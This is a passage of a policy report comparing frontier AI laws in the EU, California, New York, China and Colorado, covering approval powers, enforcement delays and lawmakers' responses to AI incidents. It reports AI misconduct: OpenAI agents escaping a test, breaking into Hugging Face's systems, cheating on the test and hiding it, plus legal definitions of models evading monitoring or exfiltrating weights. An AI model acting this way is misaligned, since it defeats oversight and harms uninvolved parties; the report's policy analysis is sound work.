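This would lower risk before deployment, so the EU rules pass the second of the three tests from the opening section. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the rules' weak point. Samwald and colleagues try to limit this freedom by making the company justify its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company that used no outside evaluator has to explain why, which gives some protection against the Kehoe problem.

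Officials get little time to review these documents before a model's release. A developer must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office access within five business days, which leaves the office about a week to read it. The report on the model is due only by release day. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim version first, and the full report with the complete test results can arrive up to 15 business days after release. By comparison, the American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA sixty days to review a new drug and the power to refuse it.

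California and New York require less. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, whom it asks to check, and how it prevents theft of the model. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. But neither state sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could probably satisfy either law with a framework that sets generous limits.

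Publication could still make a difference, because both laws turn a company's promises into obligations. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon, and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue. The risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would allow a company to loosen a limit, release a model that the old limit ruled out, and publish the change weeks later, as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime.

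The two American laws therefore pass the second test only weakly. They probably work better combined with the European rules. A company that uses one framework everywhere has to write it to the EU Code's "state-of-the-art" standard, and California can then penalise the company for breaking the framework it wrote for the AI Office.

Both states are more explicit than Article 55 about catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. They require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of that risk, by default every three months. California also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger.

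California's legislature justified these requirements partly on the grounds that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. Lord Mersey likewise did not accept extra lifeboats carried voluntarily as a reason to leave the law unchanged.

### Incidents and penalties

An incident report comes too late to prevent that incident, but it can warn officials of a worse one, depending on what companies have to report. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only kind that clearly requires no victim is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York copied the definition, so under both laws, most of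 what this report calls warning incidents could go unreported.

The EU Code is better here. Its deadlines depend on the type of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law

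The five-day rule applies even if nobody gets hurt.

Penalties differ more than the duties do. In California, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, though the state could allege several violations. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum would be €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million and €300 million for one with €10 billion. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets a higher maximum after the first offence. Both states reserve these civil penalties for large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has reporting duties, but these provisions set no fine for ignoring them.

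### What lawmakers gave up

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill provided for outside audits and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

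Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He argued that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence (reproduced in The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*).

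In the same message, Newsom wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as California Compute quotes it.

Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of whether a company deploys its model in a hospital or a video game. His objections to the scope of SB 1047 therefore apply almost as well to the law he signed. The duties changed much more than the scope. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi had argued that most of the vetoed bill amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 kept that part and dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on dangerous releases. In the previous section's invented example, dropping these lowers *M*, the loss from a mistaken rule.

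Newsom's demand for evidence also had some effect. After the veto, he convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and the new law cites the group's work. Much of SB 53 is designed to collect evidence that the state did not have. Lawmakers nonetheless weakened the bill again in its last weeks. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential.

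New York's law shrank in a similar way after both chambers passed it. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from certain kinds of misuse or unsupervised conduct by a model. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The text also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation, which would have closed part of the gap below the computing threshold. Developers had to report the theft or escape of a model within 72 hours if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been injured. Penalties went up to $10 million for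 a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek a court order to enforce the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 after negotiating a replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The replacement repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

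In exchange, New York's replacement adds an office within the Department of Financial Services, which the original lacked. The large developers pay for the office, and it can write further reporting rules as the technology changes. Mashaw thought the inspectors' board in the steamboat law of 1852 mattered more than the law's technical rules, and the same may prove true of New York's office. But the steamboat board could write rules about boilers, whereas the New York office's express power to add rules concerns what companies must report or publish.

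### Whether the harm came first

The EU AI Act combines pre-harm and post-harm rules. It bans "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or checks benefit claims. Much of this responds to harm that people had already suffered. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. The scandal was the sort of harm that the AI Act proposal addressed, but it did not cause the proposal, which the Commission made that April after several years of preparation.

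ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft classified AI systems by their use, but a model that can write a poem, a legal letter or a computer virus has no single use. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for companies developing the most capable models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final text made the duties binding but left the details to a code of practice.

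The duties for models with systemic risk partly address kinds of harm that had already occurred. The examples of systemic risk in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, which had not caused a disaster when the Act passed. They also include discrimination and disinformation "at scale", smaller versions of which were already familiar.

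The California and New York laws are narrower. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. No AI system had caused such a catastrophe when the laws passed, so both clearly pass the first test. The findings in SB 53 are also based on expert advice and advances in what models can do rather than on any particular accident, which makes the law fairly good evidence of foresight.

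The definition's phrase "single incident" leaves out AI harm that builds up gradually, however large it becomes. Leaded petrol harmed millions of children in this way.

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, but they extend an old system of controlling what people can read online. Providers must keep their services from producing content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. The authorities had policed such material long before software could write it, so the rules' speed is weak evidence about whether a government will act in advance against a danger it has never seen.

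### Who can stop a release

The EU, California and New York do not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU AI Act does require a check before sale for high-risk uses, and for some of these, such as many medical devices, an independent body must carry it out. But a developer can release the underlying general-purpose model without a certificate.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and contacts for officials. The office can ask for more information, but the section gives it no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full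 year.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three, but they apply mostly after a model's release. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and ignoring a request can bring a fine. The Commission probably could not use this power on an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. However, the notification duty gives officials an early chance to ask questions. The Commission calls its technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice", and a company that expects a recall may well agree to delay release.

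A recall cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already published. The EU Act's main sanctions are therefore least useful for open-weight models, and a power to act before release would matter most for them.

China comes closest to approval regulation. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and officials apply this to most public chatbots. Although the algorithm requirement is formally a filing, in practice a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept its application before launching. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving clearance. The Measures do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland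 China.

The Chinese system shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission without ending their industry. It is much weaker evidence that such a system controls catastrophic risk. The technical standard that companies used for these assessments from 2024 lists 31 risks, and most of them concern the content a service produces, such as political material, discrimination and rights violations. A model could pass every content check and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

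## What happened to the AI laws between passage and enforcement

The third test for an AI law is whether an authority can enforce it in time to matter. California could enforce SB 53 about a year after a state senator introduced it, while the last parts of the EU AI Act will start to apply more than seven years after the European Commission proposed them.

| Rule | Proposed | Signed or in force | Enforceable | Months from proposal |
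|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU: standalone high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| EU: high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
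| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Colorado: AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | January 2027, postponed from February 2026 | 33 |

### Sixty-three months in Europe

EU lawmakers took the first 39 of the 63 months to negotiate the Act and bring it into force. The other 24 were a waiting period they wrote into the law. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

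The 63-month figure is a little unfair to the EU, since the original draft contained no duties for general-purpose models. The lag was 44 months if counted from November 2022, when ChatGPT made that omission obvious.

Even that is slow by the industry's standards. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, or about one model every five and a half weeks. At that pace a single company would release about 19 models in the 24-month waiting period and about 50 in 63 months. Many of these releases are modest updates rather than new generations, but an update can still matter for safety. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk.

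According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, developers have even longer to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, generally until 2 August 2027. Most companies will have replaced those models several times by then, but people may still be running copies of any whose weights the developer published.

In the year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, developers notified it of their most advanced models and discussed with its officials how they assessed and reduced risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission expected to continue in much the same way afterwards, writing that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

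The gap between the AI Act's duties and their enforcement mattered in July 2026. Days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI's duty to manage systemic risks had applied for almost a year, but the AI Office could not yet compel the company to answer questions about those risks.

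### A small office and its first requests

The 36 people in Stan's headline make up the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff and the whole office more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. The two counts of the unit's staff may come from different dates.

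Either number is low for the job. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has started recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring its staff across all its work to about 165, according to Forkast. Hiring experts may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a researcher who says Europe has few of them and that many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities other than Brussels.

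The office can draw on outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel alerts the office to a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help its small staff decide where to look.

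On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

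Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some leading developers received no safety questions because officials had already been in close contact with them. Companies have to answer a formal request, and Christoph puts the maximum fine for not answering at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

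In May, Christoph suggested judging the office by whether it questioned developers routinely or waited for something to go wrong. The August requests don't quite settle this, because they came early and covered ordinary compliance but also followed several widely reported security incidents.

The Commission then became more forceful in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews story relayed by Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions but was still gathering information,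 according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Slow progress would be normal for the Commission. The Digital Services Act's duties for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it in December 2025, the first fine under the law. If the AI Office took as long, its first fine would come around the end of 2028. Christoph thinks the early platform cases were still useful, because companies took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

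Information requests are also limited by the EU's ability to check the answers, which more staff would improve. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A unit of about 40 people can read a safety report, but repeating the tests behind it for every major release would be much harder.

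### How the high-risk rules moved

The duties for frontier models started on schedule, but the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, did not. A high-risk system has to be accurate, secure and trained on suitable data, among other things. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards", documents that turn general requirements into ones an engineer can check. A company that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree with its reading.

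The Commission asked two European standards bodies for harmonised standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

National governments were late too. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce most of the high-risk rules. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026 only eight had told the European Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that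 nine countries had named both of the authorities that the Act requires, twelve had partly done so, and six had named none. The Commission had warned that it might take legal action against governments that failed to name an authority.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The European Commission refused at first, but on 19 November it proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend the Act and postpone the high-risk rules.

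The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gave preventing legal uncertainty as a reason for the delay (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The member states' governments agreed on 29 June. The new law postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. A company that had paid to prepare for August was therefore worse off than one that had counted on a delay, and companies may remember this as the next deadline approaches.

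The official explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some of the other changes had little to do with these delays. Companies now have to support learning among staff who work with AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that fewer AI systems inside products count as high-risk, and stopped applying the Act directly to machinery.

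EU lawmakers also tightened the Act in places. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and they cut the extra time companies had to label AI-generated content from six months to three (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. This complaint is useful evidence that the substance of the high-risk rules largely survived, because a critic of strict rules had good reason to welcome any real loosening.

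### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Newsom signed it and 23 months after its sponsor introduced an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed. California moved faster than the EU partly because its law requires less. SB 53 needs no technical standards, and the largest developers already had safety frameworks. Anthropic published a version written for the new law in December 2025, called the Frontier Compliance Framework.

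The effect of the incident reports is hard to judge because developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and does not have to publish an anonymised summary until January 2027. During the law's first year, outsiders could not know how many reports companies had filed.

The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, the company's own framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that its framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general, who alone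 can bring a case under the law, had not announced one by that spring. Enforcement depends heavily on how a framework is drafted, since a company can be held only to what it clearly promised.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, a little over a year after Governor Hochul first signed it. The act's new office can use that time to hire staff, but developers have no duties for it to enforce until the act applies.

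### Colorado and the executive order

Colorado went further than any other state in regulating everyday uses of AI, but it also made the largest retreat. Its 2024 Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate unlawfully. Governor Jared Polis stated his reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025 and postponed the Act to the end of June 2026.

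In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system contributes to an important decision and explain a decision that goes against them.

The federal government had added pressure by then. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome, and it singled out Colorado's. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list them, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked for a bill to preempt, or override, state AI laws. An executive order cannot do this by itself, because only Congress or the courts can set aside a state's statute. In July 2025 the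 Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In April it joined a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's Act, and the legislature replaced the Act the following month. The lawsuit probably made revision more urgent but did not start it. Polis had wanted changes from the beginning, and the first delay came months before the order. The order had even less visible effect on the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order and signed the replacement text in March.

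### Weakening or repair

The Collingridge dilemma predicts that lawmakers will weaken rules as an industry grows, and Brussels and Colorado both seem at first to have done so. The test proposed earlier was whether the evidence about the danger had changed or only the size of the industry. Between 2024 and 2026, AI investment grew enormously but nobody found that hiring software was harmless, so by that test the delays look like weakening.

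But the test leaves out a third possibility, that the danger was real and the rule was not ready. The European dates partly support this explanation. The standards bodies had missed their first deadline before the companies published their letter, and no harmonised standard would have existed if the high-risk rules had applied in August 2026. Postponing a rule after finding a fault in it is close to what Collingridge recommended. But late standards cannot explain why the duty on staff training was loosened, and governments that had failed to name authorities on time were granting relief to themselves as well as to companies.

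The number of companies that have to change what they do may predict a late retreat from a rule better than the money invested in AI does. If entrenchment were the main cause, the developers of frontier models should have gained the most, because they have the largest investments to protect. But the EU kept the start date for their rules, although the companies' letter had asked for a pause there too, and California enforced its law on time. The frontier laws in California and New York did lose their strictest provisions before they took effect, but mostly while lawmakers and governors were still negotiating. The high-risk rules, which were postponed, apply to banks, employers and manufacturers across the economy, many of which had paid little attention until the compliance date came near.

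Colorado fits the repair explanation less well than the EU does. Its first postponement gave legislators time to fix the Act, and they then removed its central duty. But the governor already had doubts on the day he signed the law, so entrenchment over the following two years can only partly explain the removal.

The European delay will be easier to judge in 2027. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for standalone systems. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards are ready early, and the rules apply even if the standards are late. A second postponement after most of the standards had appeared would be strong evidence that the rules were being weakened.

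## How lawmakers responded to AI harms and incidents in 2025 and 2026

The EU, California and New York wrote their rules for frontier models without waiting for an accident. By 2025 AI was visibly hurting people, and serious warning incidents followed in 2026. Four episodes give a rough test of whether such events speed up lawmaking. Families blamed companion chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, and people used AI to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at breaking into software, though no disaster followed. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

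The table gives the image episode two rows, because American and European lawmakers reacted to different events.

| Event | Widely known from | What was already waiting | Binding law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to companion chatbots | October 2024 | Little at first; SB 243 by the second major lawsuit | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Fake nude images of school pupils | October 2023 | Bills on intimate images since 2016 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
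| Sexual images made with Grok | January 2026 | An EU bill about other parts of the AI Act | EU ban, July 2026 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos model | April 2026 | A House framework in preparation | None | 8 weeks to voluntary reviews |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | July 2026 | The Great American AI Act, a June draft | None by early December | Over 4 months so far |

### Companion chatbots

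A companion chatbot keeps up a relationship with its user over many conversations, as a friend or romantic partner might. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and the case became national news. In January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill to regulate companion chatbots. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The legislature passed SB 243 about two weeks later, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October.

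SB 243 requires a company to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

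SB 243 is fairly clearly a rule that followed harm, since Padilla introduced it three months after the Setzer lawsuit. The Raine lawsuit, filed two weeks before the final vote, is weaker evidence of a reaction because California's legislative session was ending and any bill that members wanted in 2025 needed a vote by mid-September anyway.

California chose the milder of two bills even after children's deaths had made the news. Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. He argued that AB 1064 might amount to a total ban for minors. Legislators had also removed a part of SB 243 restricting features designed to keep users hooked. The first prediction drawn from Collingridge was that early rules will favour disclosure over restraint, and it seems to hold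 here even though the rule came late.

Congress did much less in response to the same deaths. Senators held a hearing in September 2025, and Republican senators wrote to the heads of four companies about their safeguards. On 30 September, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Nine months later, senators were still introducing bills on the subject, including one that would require design safeguards and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). The news coverage was also the same for both legislatures, so something else must explain the difference in speed, probably the number of people in Washington who can block a bill.

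### Sexual images made without consent

Software for putting one person's face on another person's body spread online in late 2017. Congress had already spent about a year considering bills against sharing intimate images without consent. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, turned ordinary photographs of her and other girls into fake nudes and shared them. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition that December, but the House ran out of time. In the next Congress, the House approved it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

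The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress real women and some children in photographs, and the pictures spread widely. American victims could not yet invoke the 48-hour rule, which took effect on 19 May 2026. The Act was also aimed at people who publish such images and sites that host them, and did not require companies to stop their software from making them.

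The EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or sexual images of children. The Commission's November 2025 bill to postpone the high-risk rules contained nothing on the subject until the European Parliament and the member states added the ban. The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December.

Seven months is quick for the EU, which took 39 to bring the original AI Act into force. The speed was partly due to lucky timing. EU institutions were eager to pass the bill postponing the high-risk rules before the first of them applied in August, so anything attached to it could also pass quickly. In most of the historical cases, someone had drafted a remedy before the disaster. Lawmakers had not drafted a ban in this case, but they were able to add one to a bill that was about to pass.

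Both laws were also easy to support, because hardly any legislator will defend making nude pictures of schoolchildren and a large AI company loses little by having to prevent it. The ban resembles the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments accepted partly because it required them to give up little.

### Mythos and the White House

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the main operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of companies and other organisations, so that they could repair the flaws before someone else had a similar tool.

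The White House had spent the previous year opposing new AI rules, and in December 2025 it had issued an order threatening states that adopted them. About eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The reviews covered cybersecurity, where Mythos had shown its ability, so the announcement probably influenced the order.

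The administration's next step is harder to attribute to Mythos. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and dismissed talk of danger as a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Fifteen days later his administration announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised cooperating with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face, a researcher's resignation and public warnings from the industry had all come between April and September, and any of them could have mattered more than Mythos.

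Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and the company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

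The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than it looks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" put the administration's current approach into law. If this is right, the United States had something like approval regulation within eight months of Mythos, without a vote in Congress. The weakness of such a system is that a president can end it as quickly as it began.

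Of these episodes, Mythos comes closest to contradicting the prediction that strict limits will come only after an incident. Anthropic learned of a danger through testing and held the model back while doing so was still easy. But the company imposed that strict limit itself, and lawmakers enacted nothing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Some of them escaped the test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents eventually took part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had also cheated on the test and spent days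 trying to hide it.

The breach harmed a company, but the harm was tiny compared with the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the frontier laws address. It fits this report's definition of a warning incident almost exactly, and OpenAI called it a warning about the risks of more capable AI.

California's existing law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the incident for the escape alone, since nobody was hurt. The attempts to hide the cheating might have qualified as deception, though OpenAI could have argued that they happened inside a test and did not raise the risk of catastrophe. The European code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better.

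Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared on 23 July, the same week OpenAI disclosed the breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, a requirement California had dropped after the veto of SB 1047. It would also let the government order a shutdown. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) presented the bill as a response to the breach.

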